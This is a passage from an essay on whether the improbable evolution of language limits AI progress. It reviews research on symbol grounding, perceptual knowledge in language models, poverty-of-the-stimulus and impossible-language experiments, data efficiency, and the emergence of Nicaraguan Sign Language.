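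So even on Harnad's account, people can learn most words from other words. *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue between Harnad and ChatGPT, distinguishes direct grounding, which comes through the senses and the body, from indirect grounding, which comes through verbal descriptions. Text can supply any amount of indirect grounding, but Harnad thinks indirect grounding has to rest on some direct grounding, which language models lack. He acknowledges that they perform surprisingly well anyway. In the published version, he suggests that some of their coherence comes from constraints in human language that appear only at large scale, and that a dictionary would be too small to show.

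### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the objection to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between the words people use and what people intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. To show why words alone would not be enough, they tell a story about an octopus.

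Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns. After listening long enough, it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

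The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks B to try it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it can send the kind of praise that B gave earlier inventions. The reply satisfies A only because A reads a meaning into it. Later, a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. B never discussed anything like this, so the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning.

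The bear example has turned out to be a poor prediction of how language models behave. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless answers, but current models give sensible advice about bears. The octopus heard only two people chatting, while the training text of a language model includes hiking guides, accounts of bear attacks and instructions for sharpening sticks. Developers have also added images and human feedback, so current models aren't a clean test of text alone. Their good advice also doesn't refute the claim about meaning, because a model could conceivably give it without understanding what a bear is. But the story is persuasive mainly because the octopus fails, so if models don't fail, critics need other evidence that something important is missing.

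In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to each other, and that it isn't mainly a link to objects. Understanding "uncle", for example, is largely a matter of knowing how uncles relate to parents, siblings and children, and people understand "unicorn" even though there are no unicorns to point at. A model could learn such relations from text. Piantadosi and Hill say we can find out whether it has by studying how its internal states relate to each other, since the kind of data it trained on doesn't settle the question. Their argument works better for "uncle" than for "sour", because someone could relate "sour" correctly to other words without knowing how sour things taste.

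In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière accept that a link to the world matters but think that training can create one. The needle of a fuel gauge is about the fuel because it moves with the fuel level and because engineers designed it to do so. Similarly, they argue, a model's internal state can be about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if training shaped it to do so. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. If raters reward true answers, training favors internal states that track the facts. On this view, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. The argument is weaker for a model that has only been through pretraining, because pretraining rewards matching what people wrote, whether or not it was true.

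The dispute about meaning may never end, but it matters to a forecast only if it affects what AI can do. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* similarly argues that if researchers can't measure any difference between concepts learned from text and concepts learned with perception, they have little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the question they are studying.

### Recovering colors from text

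Color is a good place to look for a difference, since a text-only model has never seen any. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether such models still learn which colors look alike.

They used data from 51 Americans who had named 330 colored chips, and kept the 18 most common color terms. They placed each term in CIELAB, a space whose three dimensions run from dark to light, from green to red and from blue to yellow. Distances in this space roughly match how different two colors look to people. They then put sentences such as "the skirt is red" into three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and recorded the list of numbers that each model computed for the color word. (These older models learned by filling in hidden words or spotting replaced ones, and not by predicting the next word.)

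For each of the 153 pairs of the 18 color terms, Abdou and colleagues calculated how similar the two terms were in the model and in color space, then checked whether the two measures ranked the pairs in the same order. A score of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. When all the colors appeared in the same set of sentences, the best scores were 0.24 for BERT and 0.23 for ELECTRA. In both BERT and color space, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and gray. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colors.

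In a second test, the researchers fitted a formula that converted a model's numbers into color coordinates. They scored it by the share of the variation in color it explained on chips not used in the fitting, minus the share it explained when they assigned colors to chips at random. BERT scored 0.76 and ELECTRA 0.78.

Counting which words appear within one to three words of each color term scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the second test, nearly as high as the neural networks. The counts did worse on the first test, at 0.11 to 0.17, but fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23. So the words people write near color terms carry some information about how the colors look, and fairly simple programs can find it.

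This only partly supports premise 3. A score of 0.24 is a weak match. In the second test, the researchers fitted the formula using real color coordinates, so they supplied the link between the model and the colors. The model had the distances between colors roughly right, but someone who had seen the colors still had to line up its arrangement with them.

### Rating thousands of words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, extended the comparison to about 4,400 English words. They used human ratings of 18 features from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Seven of the features, such as how pleasant a word is or how easy it is to picture, aren't tied to a particular sense or movement. Six measure how much people experience what a word refers to through each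 sense, including the sense of the body's internal state, and five measure how much they experience it through actions of the feet, hands, mouth, torso or head.

The researchers gave four models nearly the same instructions that the human participants had received. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. When asked how much they experienced things through the senses, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much human beings experience things that way.

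The table shows how closely the two OpenAI models matched average human ratings, where 1 again means identical rankings. The visual, imageability and foot or leg figures come from *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), a preprint of the same study.

| What people rated | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| How pleasant the thing is | 0.90 | 0.93 |
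| How concrete it is | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| How easy it is to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much they experience it with the feet or legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

People also disagree with each other, so a fair test is whether a model agrees with individual people as well as people agree with each other. The models showed no detectable shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for features not tied to a sense or movement, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for movement. All six successes on the senses and movement came from GPT-4. The text-only models fell short on every sense and every part of the body.

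Xu and colleagues then tested whether images had helped, in which case the gains should be largest for features related to sight. For each feature, they measured how closely people's ratings matched their ratings of visual experience. The closeness of this match accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% for Gemini and PaLM. Ratings of touch also improved, perhaps because people can often tell how an object would feel by looking at it.

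This is suggestive, but the models differed in many ways besides images, and the companies have not published the details. Two results in the paper also weaken the explanation from images. In the human ratings, taste has almost no relation to sight, with a correlation of 0.01, so images are unlikely to explain the improvement on taste. GPT-3.5 did badly there, while GPT-4's ratings matched people's about as well as people's matched each other's. The researchers also found that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text, performed about as well as GPT-4. They present this as support for their conclusion, since DeepSeek-V3 still had trouble with the senses and movement, but it also suggests that GPT-3.5 had not reached the limit of what text contains.

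*The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated, with 21 language models, two studies in which people list the properties that abstract concepts bring to mind. The models' answers differed widely and consistently from people's, even though abstract concepts should have favored the models. People mention sensations, feelings and social situations even for abstract words. The result contrasts with earlier studies, which found that models can approximate human ratings of emotion and sensation.

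The paper also reports features inside Google's Gemma models that correspond to the senses, bodily states and social life. So the models seem to have some of the information but don't mention it the way people do. This is a real difference, but it's unclear how much it would limit a model's work. For example, an engineer may associate "risk" with a tight stomach, but she doesn't need to mention that to calculate the load on a bridge.

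### What people born blind know

People blind from birth provide a human comparison. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) tested 20 of them and two groups of sighted people. Participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and color, among other tasks. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except color.

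Blind participants' errors suggest that they inferred what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For instance, they tended to give bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. The result for color would be surprising if blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, because sighted people found color the easiest feature to put into words, which should have made it the easiest to pick up from conversation.

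Bedny's group found the same division between facts and understanding in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged two bananas more likely to share a color than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. Both groups also reasoned alike about imaginary objects, whose colors nobody could have told them.

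These studies show that a person can learn a great deal about appearance without seeing, but they don't show that text alone is enough. Blind people can still handle a banana, hear a bird and walk around a car, while a text-only model has no senses. Xu and colleagues note that information from touch overlaps with information from sight.

### How to read a grounding test

When a text-only model does well on tests like these, its training text must have contained the information, and the model must have been able to extract it. That doesn't show that the model could apply the information to objects in a room. For example, a model may correctly rate a ripe tomato as closer in color to a brick than to a lime, but testing whether it can pick out the tomato requires giving it a camera.

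A model can also score well by repeating memorized descriptions, such as the statement on thousands of web pages that bananas are yellow. The human ratings of words are public too, so its training text may include some of the answers. Xu and colleagues checked their results against other collections of ratings and mostly found similar correlations, for example 0.83 instead of 0.90 for GPT-3.5 on pleasantness. This makes it less likely that the results depended on a particular set of questions, but it can't rule out memorization, because those other ratings were also public. Questions about new objects are a better test, like those in the study of imaginary objects with blind participants. A tester could describe an unfamiliar shape, say it has been turned over, and ask which side now faces down.

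Poor scores are harder to interpret. The text may lack the information, the model may be too weak to extract it, or the model may have extracted it but not used it in its answer. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that further training on some of the human ratings of sensory and physical experience can substantially improve a model's performance on such ratings. The model could already have had the knowledge in a form that the original question didn't draw out, or the ratings could have taught it something new. Only a test on features left out of the extra training would distinguish between these explanations.

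If text leaves something out, developers can use other data. Images show shape, color and layout. Video adds how things move, fall and break, but it shows how heavy they are only through their motion. A robot can record the force its motors use and what happens next, so it can learn what would have happened if it had pushed harder. None of these supplies hunger or the taste of salt, so some gaps would remain. But to run a restaurant, a model needs to know a good deal about hunger rather than feel it, and people have written about hunger at length.

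### Would missing grounding be another hard step?

Even if text lacks something that human-level AI needs, and more text won't fix it, the improbability of language would hold AI back only if the missing part was also the improbable part. The experiments found that the missing part was mostly knowledge of the senses and of movement. Animals could sense and move hundreds of millions of years before anyone spoke, so those abilities weren't what was special about the origin of language.

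We also have evidence that clever use of the senses is not especially hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use independently of our lineage. Relative to body size, they have more nervous tissue than fish or reptiles.

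Crows and ravens last shared an ancestor with humans about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and pass on how they use them. The elephant line separated from ours about 100 million years ago. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and can recognize themselves in mirrors.

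The observation selection effect doesn't undermine this evidence, because it guarantees only that evolution succeeded among the observers' own ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like ours that have observers and that it evolves on all of them. Finding bats on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. Crows and octopuses, which aren't our ancestors either, are similar evidence against the idea that complex learning and tool use are extremely improbable, at least once animals have nervous systems.

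That last condition matters because these animals and humans all inherited their nervous systems from one distant ancestor. If that ancestor was extraordinarily lucky, we can't learn how lucky it was from its descendants' later successes. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to eyes, which evolved in many lineages with very different designs. All these eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, which the common ancestor already had. Likewise, some obscure feature of early nerve cells could have been both very unlikely to arise and essential to later intelligence.

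They also caution that an octopus's intelligent behavior may come from a brain design that can't be extended much further, just as a chess program can't be extended to other kinds of thinking. If so, the evolution of octopuses would be weaker evidence about how hard it is to build a mind that combines their skills with human ones.

Neither caveat makes the improbability of evolving language an obstacle for AI again. If the evolution of nervous systems took unusual luck, that hard step came more than half a billion years ago, and developers would face it whether or not language was hard to evolve. Shulman notes in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that early hard steps are less of a worry for AI because researchers can dissect animal nervous systems. Machines can already do much of what these nervous systems do. Artificial neural networks recognize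 objects in photographs, and models such as RT-2, which Xu and colleagues mention, turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

A network can learn which words go with which images by training on the huge number of captioned pictures on the web. This would help even if connecting words with what the senses report was part of the hard step. A defender of the hard step could argue that this connection may have been the improbable part, since crows see and use sticks but have no word for "stick". Grounding would then be part of the origin of language, but a network would still only have to learn what "stick" refers to, because people have already invented the word and labeled pictures with it.

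Supplying the missing experience could still take a long time. Robots are expensive, break, and gather experience only as fast as the physical world allows. Shulman and Bostrom thought that evolving AI in real robot bodies could take millions of years for this reason. Developers who start with trained networks and use simulations have much less to do, however. If grounding turns out to be a bottleneck, a forecaster should add time for collecting data and building robots. Past progress in robotics is some guide to how much time to add, but nobody knows the odds that language would evolve.

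## Checking whether the ability to learn a language had to evolve

A kitten that grows up beside a baby hears much the same speech, but only the baby learns to talk. A body of language is useless without something that can learn from it, so the improbable step in the origin of language may have been the evolution of a creature that could learn it, as Chomsky's account allows. This is an objection to premise 4 of the inherited-text argument, that developers can afford to build and train a system that can extract language from text.

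Language models write fluent English, so developers have clearly found a way to give them some kind of language-learning ability. A forecast depends on whether this ability does the same job as the human one, and whether it needs so much data that it fails where people succeed.

### The poverty of the stimulus

The best-known argument that children need an evolved head start is the poverty of the stimulus, which goes back to Chomsky's work in the 1960s. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) set it out in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. A child has to find the right rule among many candidates, but the sentences she hears are limited and messy, and they fit several of the candidates. Children reliably settle on the right rule anyway. It's hard to see how a learner with only general abilities would do that, so the conclusion is that children must have inborn preferences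 specific to language.

English yes/no questions are the usual example. A child who hears "The man will leave" and "Will the man leave?" could draw either of two conclusions:

- Move the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "will" or "did") to the front.
- Move the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front.

Both rules work for short sentences, but they give different questions for a sentence like "The man who did read the book will leave." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Did the man who read the book will leave?", which no English speaker would say, while moving the main one gives "Will the man who did read the book leave?" To apply the second rule, a child has to treat "the man who did read the book" as a single unit, however many words it contains.

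Sentences that could teach her the difference are rare. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues cite an estimate that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children, and they found about 0.2% in their own collection of text and speech. Yet in one experiment they cite, children aged about four and a half to six formed such questions correctly 80% of the time, compared with 38% for younger children.

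The argument's weakest step is inferring an inborn grammar from the rarity of examples. Other sentences may supply indirect evidence. For example, a child who hears "He will leave" can notice that "he" replaces the whole phrase about the man and the book. The preference for treating phrases as units might also be useful for many things besides language. Researchers could only speculate about these possibilities until they had language models, which can learn without a built-in grammar.

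### What a network starts with

Any learner that generalizes beyond its examples has to favor some patterns over others, a tendency researchers call an inductive bias. A child's biases come from evolution, while a network's come from its design and how developers train it.

Nearly all current language models use a design called a transformer. When a transformer predicts the next token, it can draw on all the earlier tokens in its input at once, and training determines how much weight each one gets. Nothing in the design identifies nouns, clauses or main verbs. A transformer also doesn't gradually forget its input as a person does, and it has to learn from added position signals which words are near each other.

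Even so, training can lead a network to the right rule for questions, which is based on phrases. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes two experiments that used the same data. In the first, researchers trained an older kind of network to turn statements into questions, and it learned a rule based on word order. In the second, other researchers used a more realistic training goal, and their models learned the right rule. So an ordinary engineering choice gave the models a preference for phrase-based rules, which, according to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, humans get from their genes.

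Futrell and Mahowald allow that children may have inborn biases, but they think the success of language models counts against the view that these biases must be rigid and specific to language. In large networks, the biases look more like a collection of mild preferences, many of which are also useful for other tasks.

### Impossible languages

If children are born with biases about grammar, there should be conceivable languages they can't learn in the normal way, which linguists call impossible languages. A typical example has a rule that depends on counting, such as putting a marker exactly four words after the verb. No known language has a rule like that. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility", and took this as a sign that the programs have little in common with human learners.

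Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim by systematically altering English text. They trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 transformer, from scratch on each version five times, with different random starting points. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence. One put every second token first and then the rest, so that "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" began "He his messy". Others reversed all or part of the sentence, or moved the verb's ending four words to the right.

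They measured learning by perplexity, which is e raised to the average of the pretraining penalty, −log p. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

Normal English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. Random shuffles had the highest, followed by shuffles that used a fixed order for each sentence length. Reversed English was much closer to normal, and the versions with a counting rule differed very little from their control. Kallini and colleagues also examined the displaced verb endings and found that the models had learned to predict where they would appear, though less well than in the natural position. They concluded that GPT-2 has a bias that suits human language, and suggested that the bias is toward patterns in which nearby words predict each other.

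Bowers and Mitchell, whose earlier experiments Chomsky had relied on, draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025), they point out that a random shuffle has no word order to learn, so any learner would do badly on it. A shuffle with a fixed order for each sentence length is in effect many small languages. They think it is more telling that GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English.

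Their point about random shuffles is right, but it doesn't apply to fixed shuffles. A reversible rearrangement neither adds nor removes information, so a perfect learner would reach the same perplexity on English and on any reversible scrambling of it. Where GPT-2 does worse on a reversible version, the gap comes from GPT-2's own limits and shows which patterns are hard for it to learn.

### What the follow-ups found

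Later experiments have given mixed results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on 12 languages, using about 10 million words of the same content in each. Every real language was easier for GPT-2 than all its scrambled versions, except that Italian with neighboring tokens swapped was about as easy as normal Italian. But the models didn't separate real languages from impossible ones in general. Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder for GPT-2 than English with its tokens shuffled in groups of three.

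Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found even less of a preference for real languages. They compared nine languages with six altered versions of each, and the real language was easier to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. They split text into tokens differently and used a different training schedule, which could account for some of the disagreement. They reply that a real preference shouldn't disappear because of choices like these.

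One way to reconcile the results is to separate how fast a network learns from how well it eventually learns. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, built artificial languages in which the nearest few symbols don't help predict the next one, so a model has to look further back. GPT-2 came within 1% of the best possible score on all of them, but it took longer when the useful symbols were further away. In languages this simple, more training made up for the model's bias toward nearby symbols. Human languages are far more complicated, so the same may not hold for them.

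Model size also seems to matter. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with much larger models. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on an altered version of English than on its control.

| Change to English | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
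| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Every second token first | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Verb ending moved four words | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |

The gaps were smaller in the larger models wherever the altered text had a pattern to learn. For random shuffles, the gap grew with size within each family of larger models, which makes sense because a better model's predictions benefit more from word order, and shuffling removes that benefit. Size may not fully explain the smaller gaps, though, because Llama and Qwen had already been pretrained on ordinary text, and Jia and colleagues only trained them further on the altered versions. A model already trained on English can learn to undo the scrambling, which is easier than learning a strange language from nothing.

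We also know little about how well people would do on these tests. Raising a child on an impossible language would be "deeply unethical", as *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) notes, but adults have tried to learn small sets of impossible rules. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) cites brain scans in which a network that includes Broca's area, a region involved in grammar, responded differently to impossible rules. But Futrell and Mahowald point out that in one of these studies, people learned the impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one.

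The dispute is about whether we can learn anything about human learning from language models, and a forecaster doesn't need to settle it. If networks learn impossible languages as easily as English, they must have learned English without the human biases. If impossible languages are harder for them, engineers have given them a useful bias without needing it to evolve. Neither result suggests that the low odds of evolving the human ability to learn language constrain AI.

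### The gap in data

The stronger evidence that models lack a human-like ability to acquire language is how much text they need. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues use 100 million words to represent what a child has taken in by early adolescence. Estimates for age five range from 6 million to 60 million words. Current models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026).

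A model trained on one trillion words has read 10,000 times as many words as a young teenager who has heard 100 million, and about 33,000 times as many as a five-year-old who has heard 30 million. With ten trillion words of training, the model would have read 100,000 times as many as the teenager has heard.

These ratios exaggerate how much text a network needs for grammar. The same trillions of words also teach a model chemistry, law, programming and dozens of other languages, far more than any teenager knows. The word counts also leave out some of the help that children get from adults, who point at things and respond to what a child says, and from evolution, which shaped the child's brain before she heard a word. If Karpathy is right to compare pretraining to evolution, some of the extra text makes up for the network not starting with a brain shaped by evolution.

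### Training on a child's share of words

Researchers have run the BabyLM Challenge every year since 2023 to find out how much a network can learn from less text. Entrants in its two main tracks train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, then compare results on the same tests. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that models may go through the text up to ten times, and that the rules don't limit computing power. A model in the larger track can therefore process up to a billion words, counting repeats.

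The 2025 challenge ranked models separately on language tasks and on how closely they resembled people. In the 10-million-word track, the winner on language tasks was trained to fill in hidden words, and the choice of hidden words changed during training. Other strong entries combined this method with next-word prediction. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for the 2026 challenge, covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

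Yang, Bisazza and colleagues used similar amounts of text to test the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. They trained transformers on 10 million to 100 million words. In the smaller sets, about three-quarters of the text was transcribed speech. For sets of up to 50 million words, they also made versions without any sentences that gave direct evidence of the relevant rules. They then gave each model pairs of sentences and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the grammatical one, so guessing would score 50%.

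Besides questions, the tests covered three other kinds of rule. One concerns who "herself" can refer to in "The boy said the girl likes herself." Another rules out questions such as "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" The third allows "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?" The table compares the models with the older children in earlier studies, most of them aged four to six.

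| Rule | Older children | 10 million words, direct examples removed | 100 million words | Original GPT-2 (40 GB of text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 80% | 56% | 52% | 79% |
| "Herself" and "himself" | 89% | 53% | 73% | 78% |
| Limits on "who" and "what" questions | 78–93% | 68% | 82% | 95% |
| "Wanna" | no figure | 78% | 92% | 44% |

The children had to act out sentences or produce their own, so their scores aren't exactly comparable with the models'. Still, models that had never seen a direct example scored above chance on all four rules. Putting the direct examples back made no consistent difference, so the models were learning mainly from indirect evidence. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) reports that other researchers have found the same thing with different constructions, including the unusual one in "a lovely three weeks".

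On the classic example, though, the small models hardly did better than guessing, and ten times as much text didn't help. People who think children have a special advantage can fairly cite this result. The original GPT-2, which trained on far more text, got 79%, and GPT-5.4, a recent OpenAI model, scored above 90% on every part of the test. GPT-5.4's score shows that developers can get past the small models' limit, but not whether more text, a larger network or later training made the difference. Its training text may also have included linguistics papers about these constructions.

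Yang, Bisazza and colleagues also tried giving models learning biases that children might have. They trained one model on sequences of nested brackets before English, guided another with diagrams of sentence structure, and gave a third a short memory that lengthened during training. The sentence diagrams and the short memory improved scores on broad grammar tests, but none of the three methods consistently helped with the rules in the table. Nobody has yet found a bias that makes networks learn as efficiently as children, so it is still unclear what the human advantage is.

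### Learning a language from a grammar book

A model that has finished pretraining may be able to learn another language from much less text. Kalamang, spoken by fewer than 200 people in eastern Indonesia, is a good test because almost nothing on the web is written in it. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) gave language models a linguist's description of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences, then asked them to translate. The models produced partly correct translations but did worse than a person who had studied the same materials.

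A grammar book contains explanations and examples. The Kalamang book explains that adding an ending to *leng*, "village", gives *lenget*, "villager", and that such a word can take further endings. It then gives a Kalamang sentence with the translation "He gathered the village people." Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, separated the explanations from the translated examples to see which helped LLMs translate. Almost all the benefit came from the examples.

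This suggests that the models were matching new sentences to ones they had seen, and made little use of rules that a person could have applied. But Futrell and Mahowald warn against assuming that the limits of today's models are permanent, and the warning applies even more to the models in both studies, which date from 2023 and 2024.

The test also differs from what a child does, because a model that reads a Kalamang grammar already knows other languages and a good deal about what people write, like Harnad's scholar deciphering a dead language. Good performance would show that the model can learn another language with little additional training, which is useful to developers, but not that it could have learned its first language with little training.

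### Cost matters more than the route

To replace a translator or a programmer, a model needs the ability to use language, and developers need to be able to pay for it, but the model doesn't have to learn the way a child does. Developers have already paid for this ability in widely written languages. The extra text a model needs already existed, and developers could buy the computing power to process it.

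The observation selection effect doesn't weaken this evidence, because people would have existed to ask the question whether or not engineers had found a network that could learn language. Engineers found one within decades, which is evidence that such learners are not extraordinarily hard to find. They did have an advantage over evolution, because they could measure each design against text that people had already written, but that advantage is part of the inherited-text argument.

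Fluent output doesn't prove that a model learns the way humans do. A model that has read a trillion words may write as well as someone who has heard 100 million, and a reader can't tell from the writing how many words each learned from. Someone who judges only by fluency may therefore expect the model to learn an unfamiliar trade as quickly as an apprentice would.

The differences between how models and children learn language also don't prove that AI still faces the hard step. Bowers and Mitchell may well be right that models lack the biases that help children. Models would then be poor theories of how children learn language, but developers wouldn't necessarily have to reproduce those biases. To show that they do, critics would need to find some part of language that AI needs for its work and that networks can't learn at any affordable scale. The results from larger models make the rules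 of English grammar an unlikely candidate.

### Where the need for data would still matter

A method that needs thousands of times more text than a person needs can work only where that much text exists. It doesn't exist for Kalamang, for crafts that people teach by demonstration, for faults that have occurred in only a few machines, or for research fields that are a year old. A model can use knowledge from related fields, much as it uses English to help with Kalamang, and developers can pay experts to write more. Reinforcement learning can replace examples where a computer can score the results, as it can for many programming tasks. It helps less where a trial takes months or a mistake could injure someone.

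Learning on the job raises a similar problem. Someone who hears 100 million words by age 12 hears about 700,000 a month. Only a small part of what a new employee hears in her first month is about how her office works, but she learns from it whom to ask and which rules people ignore. A model can learn similar things from notes and past conversations kept in its input, but this doesn't change its weights. If it uses this material much less well than what it learned in pretraining, it will keep making beginner's mistakes in jobs that depend on local knowledge.

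If that weakness persists, it could delay AI that replaces experienced workers. But it probably doesn't mean that AI still faces the hard step, because octopuses and crows, whose intelligence evolved separately from ours, also learn a lot from little experience. Children may have an added advantage specific to grammar, and its evolution may even have been improbable, but models already handle grammar well.

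## Checking whether AI needs the ability to invent a language

In the late 1970s, a group of deaf children in Managua, Nicaragua, began to create a language together. They had never had one before, and no adult knew the new language well enough to teach it to them. Children who joined the group in the 1990s learned a sign language with its own grammar.

Byrnes used this case in 2025 to argue that language models lack something people have. Children who grow up around a language learn it, and groups of children with no language to learn will make one. A language model does only the first. If developers started from random weights and kept every grammatical sentence out of the training text and the prompts, the model would never begin to write grammatically. Byrnes concludes that imitation is the wrong way to think about how brains work. Someone who hears a remark she doesn't understand usually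 notices and asks about it, while a pure imitator would learn to make the same remark in similar situations. (Language models ask such questions too, since people often write them, so the difference may not show in conversation.)

Better learning from examples could close the gap in data between models and children, but it wouldn't help where there are no examples. The Nicaraguan children had the ability to invent a language. If the hard step was evolving a brain with this ability, text is only a product of such brains. Byrnes stresses that the human brain went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with no change in its basic design. A machine that acquired language without this ability might use everything people had written down and still be unable to go on inventing as they did.

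### Copying what a mind does

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), the AI researcher Sergey Levine reaches a similar view without discussing how language began. Language models learn by a simple method and end up with abilities that resemble those of a human mind. Levine suggests that this happens because training on what human minds produce copies how those minds work, rather than because the brain uses a similar learning method. He calls training "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". On this account, the models skipped the problem of finding the learning method that gave people their abilities.

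As evidence, Levine says that models that predict video haven't learned about the world as impressively as language models learned from text. They should have, if predicting what comes next were how people learn about the world. LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss the same disappointment in a published conversation. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had hoped that a system able to learn from video could learn everything else, but learning from video turned out to be much harder than learning from text.

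LeCun's explanation is that moving objects are hard to predict, which could be true whether or not Levine is right about copying. A video of a street contains the motion of every leaf, while a written description contains only the few things its writer thought worth mentioning. But the two explanations overlap, since text is easier to learn from partly because a person has already chosen what to include.

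Levine's account fits the inherited-text argument well. If a model can copy what a mind does, its developers don't need to know how minds came to do it. The account is an objection only if AI also needs the original learning method, for example to deal with things nobody has described.

### How the Nicaraguan children came together

Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other. Social attitudes kept most of them at home, and the few schools and clinics took small numbers of children, who rarely met outside class or after leaving. Deafness seldom ran in families, so parents had no sign language to pass on. Many deaf people developed home signs, gesture systems they used with hearing relatives. These systems varied widely from person to person, and no shared language emerged from them.

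The change began when special education in Managua expanded. *Children creating core properties of language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004) dates it to the opening of an enlarged elementary school in 1977 and a vocational school in 1981, and reports that the programs had about 50 deaf students at first and over 200 by 1981. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* follows one school and gives later dates, with 125 deaf students in 1981 and 251 in 1983. By either count, far more deaf children were meeting every day than ever before.

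The deaf children's teachers taught in Spanish, with little success. The children communicated with each other by gesture, and by the mid-1980s deaf teenagers were also meeting regularly outside school on weekends. The gestures grew into an early sign language, which each new group of children learned from those already there. By 2004 the language had about 800 signers, aged 4 to 45.

New grammar in this community appeared first among preadolescent children and passed to younger learners, while adults mostly didn't pick it up. *Children Creating Language* (2001) compared how two generations of signers used the space in front of them to convey grammar, and found that the systematic patterns had come from the youngest children. As a result, the most recent learners were the most fluent signers, and a researcher could see much of the language's history by filming older and younger signers on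 the same day.

### Rolling down a hill

Senghas and colleagues used this to study how the signers described movement. When a ball rolls down a hill, it rolls (the manner) and descends (the path) at the same time. A gesture can show both at once, with a hand that circles as it moves down. English uses separate words, "rolling" and "down", and many other languages make a similar division. Splitting an event into parts and ordering them is a basic feature of language, so the researchers tried to find out when Nicaraguan signers began to do it.

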